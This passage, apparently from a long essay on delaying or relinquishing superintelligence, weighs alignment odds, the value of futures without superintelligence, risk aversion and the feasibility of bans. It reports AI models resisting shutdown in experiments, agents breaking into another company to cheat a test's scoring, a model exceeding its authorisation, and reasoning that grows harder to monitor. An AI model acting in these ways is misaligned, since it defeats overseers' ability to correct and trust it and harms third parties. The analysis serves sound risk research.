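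Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that even if a superintelligence did not seek power and did exactly what its owners wanted, a few people with a near-monopoly on it could take control of everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would still call the system aligned, because they define alignment as trying to do what designers or users want. Under the broader definition, which requires humanity to keep a good future, alignment would have failed. If developers had a 60 per cent chance of making an obedient superintelligence, and somebody then had a 20 per cent chance of using it to ruin the future, the chance of alignment in the broader sense would be 48 per cent.

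### Why the rate is harder to estimate

How fast research reduces the transition risk can matter more than how high that risk is today. By Binder's rule, someone who puts the transition risk at 20 per cent and the background risk at 0.1 per cent a year should wait about 30 years if research removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year, and about 79 years if it removes a hundredth. If it removes only a thousandth, she should launch at once, because the risk from other dangers would add up faster than research could reduce the transition risk.

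We cannot determine from the surveys which of these rates is right. The median estimate of the probability of disaster doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this does not show that alignment research was going backwards. Researchers were predicting the final outcome, so anyone who already expected a year of steady progress had no reason to change their answer when it arrived. Different people also answered each time. AI Impacts could learn more by asking how likely disaster would be if somebody launched superintelligence in 2030, in 2040, and in 2060.

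*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer, because its experts considered two scenarios. They judged 18 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if people carried on as usual, but the number fell to five if people took practical precautions. The experts evidently expected precautions to help a great deal, but they were judging specific measures against much smaller catastrophes, not the effect of extra years of research on superintelligence.

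People who call for more time rarely estimate how much safer it would make us. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of AI companies, asked for tools that would let society "buy time" but did not say how much the time would reduce the risk. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said that going slower would give "much-needed time" (quoted by Shivam in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

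Recent experience is also a poor guide to what a delay would achieve, because capabilities have been advancing alongside alignment research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned in July that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. In a race, the chance of success can fall even as alignment research progresses, because developers keep building systems they understand less well. A delay that held capabilities back would let alignment research catch up.

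### Evidence that researchers can repair failures

Some failures have been surprisingly easy to correct. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would lead to their being shut down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to keep working between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

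When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2 per cent of the time. Grok 4 resisted 72 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models may have resisted mainly because they gave higher priority to finishing the problems, which would be much less worrying than a drive for self-preservation.

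Thorstad argues that the resistance proves little because nothing dangerous was at stake and there was only a single task. Those are equally good reasons not to rely too much on the repair, which was an instruction and so works only on a system inclined to follow instructions.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in a simple grid world to collect coins without preferring a longer run to a shorter one, so that they would have no reason to avoid shutdown. The agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that the agents give up useful work. If an agent could collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, it would choose each half the time and collect about 50 on average. Companies may refuse to adopt a method that makes their products less useful, even if researchers have shown that it works.

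Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This supports Carlsmith's hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. But researchers have to know about a failure before they can target it, and mitigating it may not remove all of the danger.

Better alignment methods also do not necessarily make people safer from misuse of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse, because they make AI better at doing what its users want.

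### Evidence that failures are getting harder to catch

OpenAI had not anticipated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's summary of the August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to discover how the test was scoring them and how to cheat it. They treated another company's property as a means to a better score, which is a small example of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, although as far as anyone can tell they did not seek power for its own sake.

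OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the break-in, but later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which, according to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. It is reassuring that OpenAI found this before release, but less so that a newer model still had the problem after several months in which the company had every reason to fix it.

Researchers may also be losing one of their best ways to detect such problems. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which lets people look for signs of deception or a plan to break the rules. OpenAI found this harder with GPT-6 Astra. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics notes in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* that OpenAI considers the model safer than its predecessors, although it may be less transparent. But people have less reason to trust a model's good behaviour if they can't see its reasoning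 as well.

Even if researchers can repair every fault they find in an AI, they may fail because they miss one. Suppose a superintelligence would have ten independent faults, any one of which would cause a catastrophe. If researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding each fault, they have a 35 per cent chance of finding them all. If a less transparent model reduces the chance of finding each fault to 80 per cent, their chance of finding them all falls to 11 per cent.

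### From present systems to superintelligence

Present AI can't overpower humanity, so its good behaviour may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. Failures in weak systems are easier to interpret because they show that a problem exists. But the problem may not persist in a superintelligence, since developers may solve it or better understanding may make it disappear.

How much any of this evidence matters therefore depends on whether lessons from present systems will still apply. Let s be the chance that they will, a the chance of alignment if they do, and b the chance if they don't. The overall chance of alignment is then

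s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose ten years of research would raise a, the chance of alignment if the lessons apply, from 20 to 60 per cent, and leave b, the chance if they don't, at 1 per cent. Someone who gives the lessons a 50 per cent chance of applying should expect the overall chance of alignment to rise from about 10 to 30 per cent. Someone who gives them a 5 per cent chance, perhaps because she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, should expect it to rise only from about 2 to 4 per cent.

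She would still have good reason to wait. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of alignment is 2 per cent, waiting ten years would lower her chance of reaching aligned AI by only about 0.02 percentage points, while research in that time would raise it by two. Doubt about whether present research will carry over to more advanced systems is therefore a poor reason to oppose a delay, but it is a good reason not to end one on the grounds that present systems behave well.

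The findings bear differently on the chance of alignment today and on how much a delay would help:

| Finding | Chance of alignment today | How fast waiting would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading arguments for catastrophe depend on unproven assumptions | Higher, for someone who relied on them | Little change |
| Clear instructions stopped models resisting shutdown | Slightly higher than the original resistance suggested | Slightly faster, if similar repairs work on stronger systems |
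| Automated researchers mitigated ten failures | Little change until developers use the methods | Faster |
| OpenAI's agents attacked another company to improve their scores | Lower | Little change without knowing how easily developers can prevent it |
| Similar problems appeared after OpenAI improved its safeguards | Lower | Slower |
| A new model's reasoning was harder to monitor | Lower, because people may miss faults | Slower, unless researchers find another way to detect them |

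Researchers could measure the rate more directly. Each year, one team could train faults into the newest models, and another could try to find and remove them without being told what they were. If the second team succeeded more often as the models became more capable, pessimists would have some evidence that waiting helps. They could still object that no team knows how to plant the kind of fault that a superintelligence would itself choose to hide.

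## What a future without superintelligence would be worth

Two people who agree about the odds of alignment can still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because they differ on how much a future without it would be worth. If misaligned AI would leave nothing of value, someone who thinks a future without superintelligence is worth half as much as the best future should give up superintelligence when the chance of alignment is 30 per cent, but someone who thinks that future is worth a billionth as much should build it even when the chance is one in a million.

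### The stagnation argument

Suppose that people never build advanced AI because they fear it. They live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. Nobody ever reaches another star. If the best future is worth 1 and extinction this century is worth 0, this future might be worth a billionth, which some longtermists think is about right. If so, a longtermist who dreads extinction should think giving up advanced AI is almost as bad.

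Bostrom's definitions support this view. In 2013 he listed permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could have had. Ord's definition supports the view less clearly. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential", whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. A generation that chooses not to build superintelligence doesn't destroy that potential, since later generations can choose differently. But if every generation refuses, the same good lives go unlived, whether or not this counts as an existential catastrophe.

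The argument therefore depends on its main premise, that people without advanced AI could neither settle space nor keep themselves safe for long.

### How long people would survive

The risk of human extinction from natural causes is small. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to estimate how high the risk could be in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the risk were one in 14,000 a year, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving would have been about 10 per cent, so the true risk is probably below that rate too. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests that the risk is below one in 870,000 a year.

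We can infer little from this record about dangers that people have only recently created. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each of the main dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He explained several of his figures in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses most of the others.

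| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other known human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology and dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
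| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord puts the total risk at one in six. If the dangers are independent, the total without AI is 8.7 per cent, so giving up superintelligence would roughly halve the risk. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The next table shows what would follow if these rates stayed constant.

| Risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
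|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimates without AI (8.7% a century) | 40% | Practically zero |
| A third of that (2.9% a century) | 75% | Practically zero |
| Three times that (26% a century) | 5% | Practically zero |
| Natural causes only, at 1 in 87,000 a year | 99% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Natural causes only, at 1 in 870,000 a year | 99.9% | 32% |
| Natural causes only, at Ord's 1 in 10,000 a century | 99.9% | 37% |

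If civilisation had an 8.7 per cent chance of ending each century, it would last about 1,100 years on average, about a millionth of a billion-year future.

Avoiding one catastrophe achieves little while other dangers remain high. *High risk, low reward* describes a model in which removing all of this century's risk is worth at most as much as the century itself, because people would face the same danger in the next one. Ord, however, told Wiblin and colleagues that a period this dangerous could last only a handful of centuries before people either failed or reduced the risk.

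His estimates are also several years old. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave about four years after the book came out, Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had found extreme warming less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, a new arms race seemed likely, and a foundation that had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had withdrawn. He also noted that language models could help more people make biological weapons, but he gave no new probabilities.

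Killing everyone would still be difficult. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. This is a reason to think extinction is less likely than a lesser disaster, but it is less reassuring about permanent tyranny, which would leave many survivors.

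### Whether lasting safety needs superintelligence

Suppose people lived with a risk of 8.7 per cent a century for three hundred years and then reduced it to Ord's natural rate. They would have a 76 per cent chance of getting that far and could then expect about another million years. On average, their future would be nearly 700 times as long as if the risk never fell. The value of a future without superintelligence therefore depends much more on whether the risk ever falls that low than on how high it is now.

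Anyone who expects civilisation to last 100,000 years without advanced AI already assumes much of this improvement. The risk would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent a century, roughly a ninetieth of the present figure, for civilisation to last that long on average.

Some of the necessary defences already exist. Ord describes a method of sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, which could reveal a new germ before anyone has symptoms. Better filters and germicidal ultraviolet light could clean the air in offices and schools. These measures work against new germs, and research on them does not help attackers. Vaccines have improved too, and several were ready within about a year of Covid's appearance, although experts had expected them to take at least a couple of years.

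*enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that dangerous technologies usually have more than one antidote. Governments could fight bioterrorism by watching every laboratory, but cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems might also work. Other dangers are harder to defend against. Nobody can prepare a specific defence against unforeseen dangers, which make up over a third of the non-AI risk in Ord's list, and preventing war or tyranny is largely a political problem. An aligned superintelligence might help with all of these, but that doesn't show that people could never manage without one.

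Space settlement is similar. Settling other stars would pose enormous engineering and energy problems, which people might solve much more slowly without superintelligence. But if human scientists took 10,000 years to do what a superintelligence could do in ten, a civilisation that went on to last a billion years would lose only about a hundred-thousandth of its future. The delay would be a serious problem mainly if people remained in danger during it. At the present level of risk, their chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 9,000.

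They would also have help from AI systems like AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins since Ord wrote his book. Biologists had determined about 50,000 by then. If people became as intelligent as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, they could work on vaccines and spacecraft as well as on alignment.

The stagnation argument also tends to define advanced AI broadly. In one version, the term covers any agent that can plan and understand its strategic situation. People may well need such agents to run a settlement several light years away, and developers are already building early ones. But it doesn't follow that people need a system far better than the best humans at almost everything.

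A longtermist should have some doubt that a great future requires superintelligence. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that it does, and thinks that if she is wrong, people could eventually do about as well without it. She should then value a future without superintelligence at about a hundredth of the best one, which is ten million times the stagnation argument's figure. If she instead gives people a 76 per cent chance of surviving the next three centuries, and then a 20 per cent chance of reaching a future half as good as the best, she should value it at about 8 per cent of the best one. If misaligned AI is worth nothing, she should then relinquish superintelligence at a 5 per cent chance of alignment but build it at a 10 per cent chance.

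Later generations may also reverse a ban that was meant to be permanent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people who survive another 200 years will then build superintelligence, with a 30 per cent chance of alignment. Since they have an 83 per cent chance of surviving that long, the possibility of reversal is worth about 0.12. Someone who expects the chance of alignment to stay at 1 per cent would value it at only about 0.004 and would see reversal mainly as a threat to whatever people had built in the meantime.

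### What misaligned AI might leave behind

The figures so far assume that misaligned AI would leave nothing of value, which Barnett disputes. He points out that an asteroid large enough to kill everyone might leave Earth with no intelligent life, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would remain and might build their own civilisation and settle the universe. He calls this "a catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but would not remove the possibility of the more than 10²³ future lives in Bostrom's argument.

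If he is right, relinquishment might be wrong even when alignment is hopeless. Suppose a future without superintelligence is worth a millionth of the best future, and there is a one in a thousand chance that a misaligned AI's civilisation would be worth a hundredth of the best future. That chance is worth a hundred-thousandth of the best future, ten times as much as the future without superintelligence. So a longtermist who expects little from a future without superintelligence has to think hard about what misaligned AI would do with the universe.

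A superintelligence might fill the universe with machines that feel nothing, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry assumes, without justification, that only biological brains can have the kind of experience that matters. Consciousness may have evolved more than once, which would support his view. Many people think both octopuses and humans are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Some leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. But an AI may not need experiences to plan effectively. Animals might be conscious because of how their brains evolved, and AI might reach the same level of ability by another route, without consciousness.

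The AIs might also be conscious but have worthless aims. Christiano has argued that AI descendants could just as easily resemble companies as our children, so that an automated PepsiCo might spread across the universe pursuing something like profit. Some of its workers might enjoy their lives, but only by accident. The same resources could support far more good lives if someone deliberately used them for that purpose.

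Barnett replies that few humans would use the universe that way either. Most people want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and many would rather leave nature alone than replace it with anything designed to make more beings happy. AI systems also learn from human writing, so they may share many of our ideas about what is valuable.

Rohin Shah answered him with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and that humans and misaligned AIs each hold a thousand of them, chosen at random, except that Shah's own values are certainly among the human ones. If people control the future, his values get a thousandth of the weight. If AI controls it, they get a millionth on average. AI that learns from people would probably do better than a random choice, so the difference may be smaller, but it would still favour people.

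Barnett objects that our descendants will not share our values either. A thousand years ago, hardly anyone would have agreed with utilitarians. Shah accepts this but expects to have more in common with future humans than with misaligned AI. Both claims are plausible, and together they suggest that AI successors would be worth less than human ones, though not necessarily worthless.

Someone who finds AI successors attractive still has a reason to wait. If people remain in control, they can create such beings later if they decide the beings would live well, whereas nobody can undo a takeover by misaligned AI if its civilisation proves worthless. Barnett would answer that waiting only passes the choice to a later generation, which may not choose any better. But that generation might at least know whether machines can be conscious.

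### Futures worse than extinction

A misaligned AI might also create vast suffering, even if it were indifferent to people and had no particular reason to torture them. It might run enormous numbers of conscious systems as workers and motivate them with fear or stress, much as people keep animals in factory farms without wanting them to suffer. In reply to Barnett, Charlie Guthmann said he would still care whether the 10²³ lives that followed his own death were "horrifically tortured".

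Longtermists call such possibilities suffering risks. These risks can justify relinquishment even if a future without superintelligence is worth practically nothing. Suppose a tenth of failures would create a future as bad as the best future is good, and the rest would leave nothing of value. Misaligned AI would then be worth −0.1 on average, and the break-even chance of alignment would be about 9 per cent. If only one failure in a hundred created a future that bad, the break-even chance would be 1 per cent.

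Nobody has a reliable way to estimate these chances. A longtermist who thinks an hour of agony is worse than an hour of joy is good will also give suffering more weight. If he gives agony ten times the weight of joy, even the one in a hundred figure gives a break-even chance of about 9 per cent.

People could also bring about such a future without superintelligence. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) considers a future in which ten billion people at a time live in misery for a billion years, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. An oligarchy could do this with weaker AI, or with an obedient superintelligence. Relinquishment would prevent misaligned AI from causing the suffering, but people would still have to stop one another from causing it.

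### Which lives count, and how much

A total utilitarian adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering, no matter whose it is, so she must count happy AI successors as fully as happy humans. She places great value on a future without superintelligence only if it has a reasonable chance of becoming both safe and very large. If she is confident that humanity will stay on Earth and face the present level of risk forever, she can favour giving up superintelligence only if she thinks that alignment is extraordinarily unlikely to succeed or that misaligned AI would probably do more harm than good.

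On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything if future generations never exist, so the stagnation argument has no force. The loss that counts is to people now alive, who may die of old age when superintelligence could have saved them. In Bostrom's simplest model, building superintelligence breaks even for them at about a 3 per cent chance of success, far above the one-in-a-million chance that follows from comparing 1,100 years of civilisation with a billion. On this view, the happiness of AI successors is also no reason to create them.

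A strict version of this view ignores the suffering of beings that exist only because somebody built the AI. Many people find that hard to accept because they think we have a reason not to create a miserable life, but no similar reason to create a happy one. On this asymmetric view, a small chance of a universe full of miserable machines could outweigh the benefits to everyone now alive. But future human generations will also include miserable lives, so the same view can make any long future hard to justify.

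Value might also be bounded, so that each extra life adds less as the total grows. Suppose a future of T years is worth T/(T + 1,000). A thousand years is then worth 0.5 and a billion years almost 1. Someone sure that people would last a thousand years without superintelligence should relinquish it unless the chance of alignment was above about 50 per cent. If the 1,000 in the formula were a million, a thousand years would be worth only about 0.001. A bounded view therefore supports relinquishment only if the value of more lives levels off soon enough. It also implies that a happy life is worth less if enough other people have already lived, which total utilitarians reject.

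### Aversion to risk

All these calculations compare averages. Many people would rather have a smaller, certain benefit than a gamble that is better on average. In the paper, which *The Monist* published in 2024, Pettigrew argues that longtermists should take such attitudes into account. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a risk-averse person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

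When a gamble has a good outcome with probability p and a bad one otherwise, a risk-averse person gives the good outcome a weight of R(p) instead of p. If R(p) = p^1.5, an even chance gets a weight of about 0.35. A birdwatcher with this attitude would rather be sure of seeing 36 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew considers this only moderate risk aversion.

Applying this attitude to superintelligence raises the break-even chance. The table assumes that misaligned AI is worth nothing and that people are certain to get the stated value if they give up superintelligence.

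| Value without superintelligence | Break-even chance, going by averages | Break-even chance, with moderate risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4.6% |
| One in a million | One in a million | One in 10,000 |
| One in a billion | One in a billion | One in a million |

The last two rows show that moderate risk aversion is not enough to defend relinquishment against the stagnation argument. Risk aversion makes no difference if the future without superintelligence is a gamble of the same kind. Suppose that future has a 10 per cent chance of becoming as good as the best one and is otherwise worth nothing. A risk-averse person choosing between that gamble and building superintelligence should pick the one more likely to succeed.

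The possibility of suffering changes this much more. Suppose building superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 1 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best is good, and otherwise ends in extinction. If the best future is worth 1 and extinction 0, building is worth 0.04 on average. But for the moderately risk-averse person, the chance of the best future contributes about 0.011 and the chance of the worst −0.015, so building is worse than extinction. She should relinquish superintelligence even if the future without it would be worth nothing.

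In Pettigrew's model, a donor can give money to prevent human extinction, give it to bring about a peaceful end to humanity, or do nothing. He puts the chance of a long happy future at one in 100,000 and the chance of a long miserable one at one in ten million. If the donor goes by expected value, the happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one, so preventing extinction is best. If the donor is moderately risk-averse, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, so bringing about a peaceful end is best.

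This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to defend relinquishment with risk aversion. If people could also suffer for a very long time without superintelligence, the same reasoning might favour ending humanity over letting it continue safely. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that the longtermist's moral assumptions must be wrong, but he takes no side.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who like risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader can either continue towards the summit and risk a fall that would badly injure everyone, or turn back. Five want to go on and three want to turn back, but she has no time to ask them. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the more cautious among them should count for more. Eight billion people similarly share the risk of superintelligence.

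Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also argue that the case for doing so is weaker for future people because of the non-identity problem, which arises when our choices determine who will exist. Unlike the eight climbers, who will be the same people whether they go up or down, the people in a world that builds superintelligence will soon be different from those in a world that does not, so no single group of future people exists whose caution could settle the choice.

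## Whether a ban could hold, and what it would cost

Nobody can simply choose a future without superintelligence. Governments can only try to bring one about, and somebody may build superintelligence anyway.

### What an attempt is worth

Let h be the chance that a ban holds and q the chance of alignment if it fails. As before, r is the value of a future without superintelligence, the best future is worth 1, and misaligned AI would leave nothing of value. Attempting a ban is then worth

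h × r + (1 − h) × q,

less whatever the attempt costs. Suppose r is 0.5, the ban has a 30 per cent chance of holding, and alignment would have a 5 per cent chance after a failure. The attempt is worth 0.15 + 0.035, or 0.185. It is therefore better than building at once only if the present chance of alignment, p, is below 18.5 per cent. If the ban were certain to hold, the limit would be 50 per cent.

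This seems to count heavily against a ban that will probably fail. But the limit falls so far because the example fixes the odds after a failure at 5 per cent, even for someone who thinks they are much better today. If a failed attempt leaves the odds as they are now, q equals p, and attempting a ban is better than building when

h × r + (1 − h) × p > p, or h × (r − p) > 0.

This holds whenever r is greater than p, however small h is. If a ban would be worth having, an attempt that used no resources would be worth making even with a one in a thousand chance of success. Real attempts take money and people, so Carlsmith asks how much the effort would raise the chance of restraint, and whether the same people could do more good elsewhere, for example in alignment research.

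A failed attempt at a ban can also make things worse, because careful developers might stop while careless ones carry on. Pessimists about alignment can still reasonably support a ban that is unlikely to hold, because failure would only reduce a chance of alignment they already consider small. Suppose a failed ban would halve that chance, and r is again 0.5. If the chance of alignment without a ban is 4 per cent, a ban is worth attempting when it has more than about a 4 per cent chance of holding. The ban would need a 25 per cent chance of holding if the chance of alignment is 20 per cent, and a 67 per cent chance if it is 40 per cent.

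A failed ban might still improve the odds that advanced AI goes well, if researchers made progress before it collapsed. Someone who expects those odds never to improve would see the years it lasted as its only benefit.

Someone who doesn't expect alignment research to help needs a much longer ban than someone who does. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 67 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty, and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting two hundred. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of collapse would have to be about one in 1,400.

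### Whether rivals would want to break it

Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries. One of them expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If humanity survives, the country that built superintelligence first leads the world. If neither rushed, the result for each country is somewhere between winning and losing the race.

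To work out what the country should do, we can assign values to these outcomes. Suppose a world the country leads is worth 1 to it, a world its rival leads is worth 0.5, and the world in between is worth 0.75. Suppose also that the rival assigns the same values from its own side, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows what each choice is worth to the country.

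| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival holds back, the country does better to hold back too, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If the rival rushes, the country does better to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither hunter gains by leaving the stag hunt if the other stays, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by breaking an agreement even when the other keeps it.

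With these values, the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 46 per cent likely to do the same. If it valued a world led by its rival at only 0.2, that threshold would rise to 84 per cent. If it valued that world at less than about 0.11, it would rush whatever the rival did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

The game also becomes a prisoner's dilemma if holding back reduces the risk of extinction too little. At the original values, unless a joint slowdown brings that risk below a third, each country would rather rush while the other waits. Two governments that expect the risk never to fall therefore gain little by agreeing to build more slowly. They would have to agree never to build, and each would have to value a world without superintelligence more than its own chance of winning and surviving.

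If the risk of extinction would exceed about 73 per cent when both countries rush, each should hold back even if the other rushes. But a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent whoever builds superintelligence would rush anyway, and might not even want an agreement. Carlsmith warns that mistaken beliefs like this could make the real situation worse than either game.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the winner's. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then change the numbers in three steps.

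They lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. For example, AI might help one country find another's nuclear submarines, which would tempt the first country to strike before the other did. A race would also make safety research less useful. Much of it is meant to find out whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if developers are prepared to stop. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI.

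Next, they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. Doing so might require a very large lead, and rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might create such a lead, but would also be more likely to escape the winner's control. Finally, they raise the value of holding back together from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the dangers further.

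Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of these numbers matters, and the first step does not change it. A country can agree that a race would be terrible for everyone and still gain by racing alone. Their conclusion depends on the other two steps, which make racing alone less attractive than joint restraint. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. Racing can also lead a rival to race, since it may convince the rival that restraint is hopeless.

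### What inspectors could check

A country that needs to be 84 per cent sure its rival is keeping to a ban will want to check, and the easiest things to check are chips and data centres. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, including ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Large data centres need a great deal of power and are hard to hide.

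Inspections work only while a country allows them. If it expelled the inspectors and started training, the others might have to threaten cyberattacks or air strikes. Carlsmith suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where their rivals could destroy them, so that nobody would gain much by leaving the agreement. This would reassure rivals, but it would also let them cripple one another's economies.

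Algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader who had stopped would catch up in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a ban, since fewer people would work on AI, with fewer chips for experiments. At half the speed, the smaller project would need almost nine years. AI that could do research might speed progress up again.

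Governments that sincerely fear superintelligence might still continue research on AI algorithms in secret. Carlsmith points out that if nobody can verify that others have stopped, each country may continue in case its rivals do, and the ban can then last only until someone can build superintelligence with few enough chips to evade inspectors. Countries that expect this may leave early or never join.

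He doubts that a ban could last for decades, but he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer.

A total ban would also give inspectors fewer secrets to leak than approval at every level would, because they would only have to confirm that nobody was training a new system, not learn how one worked. The risk of leaks would return when countries wanted to lift the ban.

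### Sabotage instead of trust

Countries that cannot trust one another might still restrain one another with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to secretly sabotage the project, then attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Each country would therefore hold back even without a treaty.

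Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for rival states to see and sabotage them. If AI helped companies repair their software and guard their buildings, missiles might be the only way left for rivals to sabotage them. (Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at MIRI. Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, is a different person.)

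Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system in a particular data centre. It may have to strike to keep its threat credible, and risk nuclear war. Threats also fail if the other side does not understand what would provoke an attack, and missiles cannot stop better algorithms from spreading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence could only slow AI down for a time. They are unsure whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause nuclear war, but note that the extra time might help countries reach an agreement.

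### Four possible arrangements

Barnett and Scher compare this arrangement with three others, using ratings based on their own judgement. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere and later use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" roughly continues the present policy, in which companies develop AI with little interference.

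| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Tyranny or other lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is rated best, but the ratings seem to be for a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, and someone deciding whether to attempt a halt has to multiply its benefits by the chance of success. They also say a halt is not a complete strategy, since people would still have to learn how to build AI safely.

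Building the means to stop AI development is easier to justify than stopping it. A government that doubts whether superintelligence is dangerous may still want the ability to shut AI down after an accident or a terrorist attack. If it later decides to ban superintelligence, already having that ability will make the ban more likely to hold. Barnett and Scher want governments to begin early because once companies publish sufficiently capable models, nobody may be able to recall them.

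They suggest that the United States could also pause alone at first and use its lead to negotiate with China. The sacrifice would show that it was serious. But the leading American companies might have to resume within months if China refused.

### Precedents

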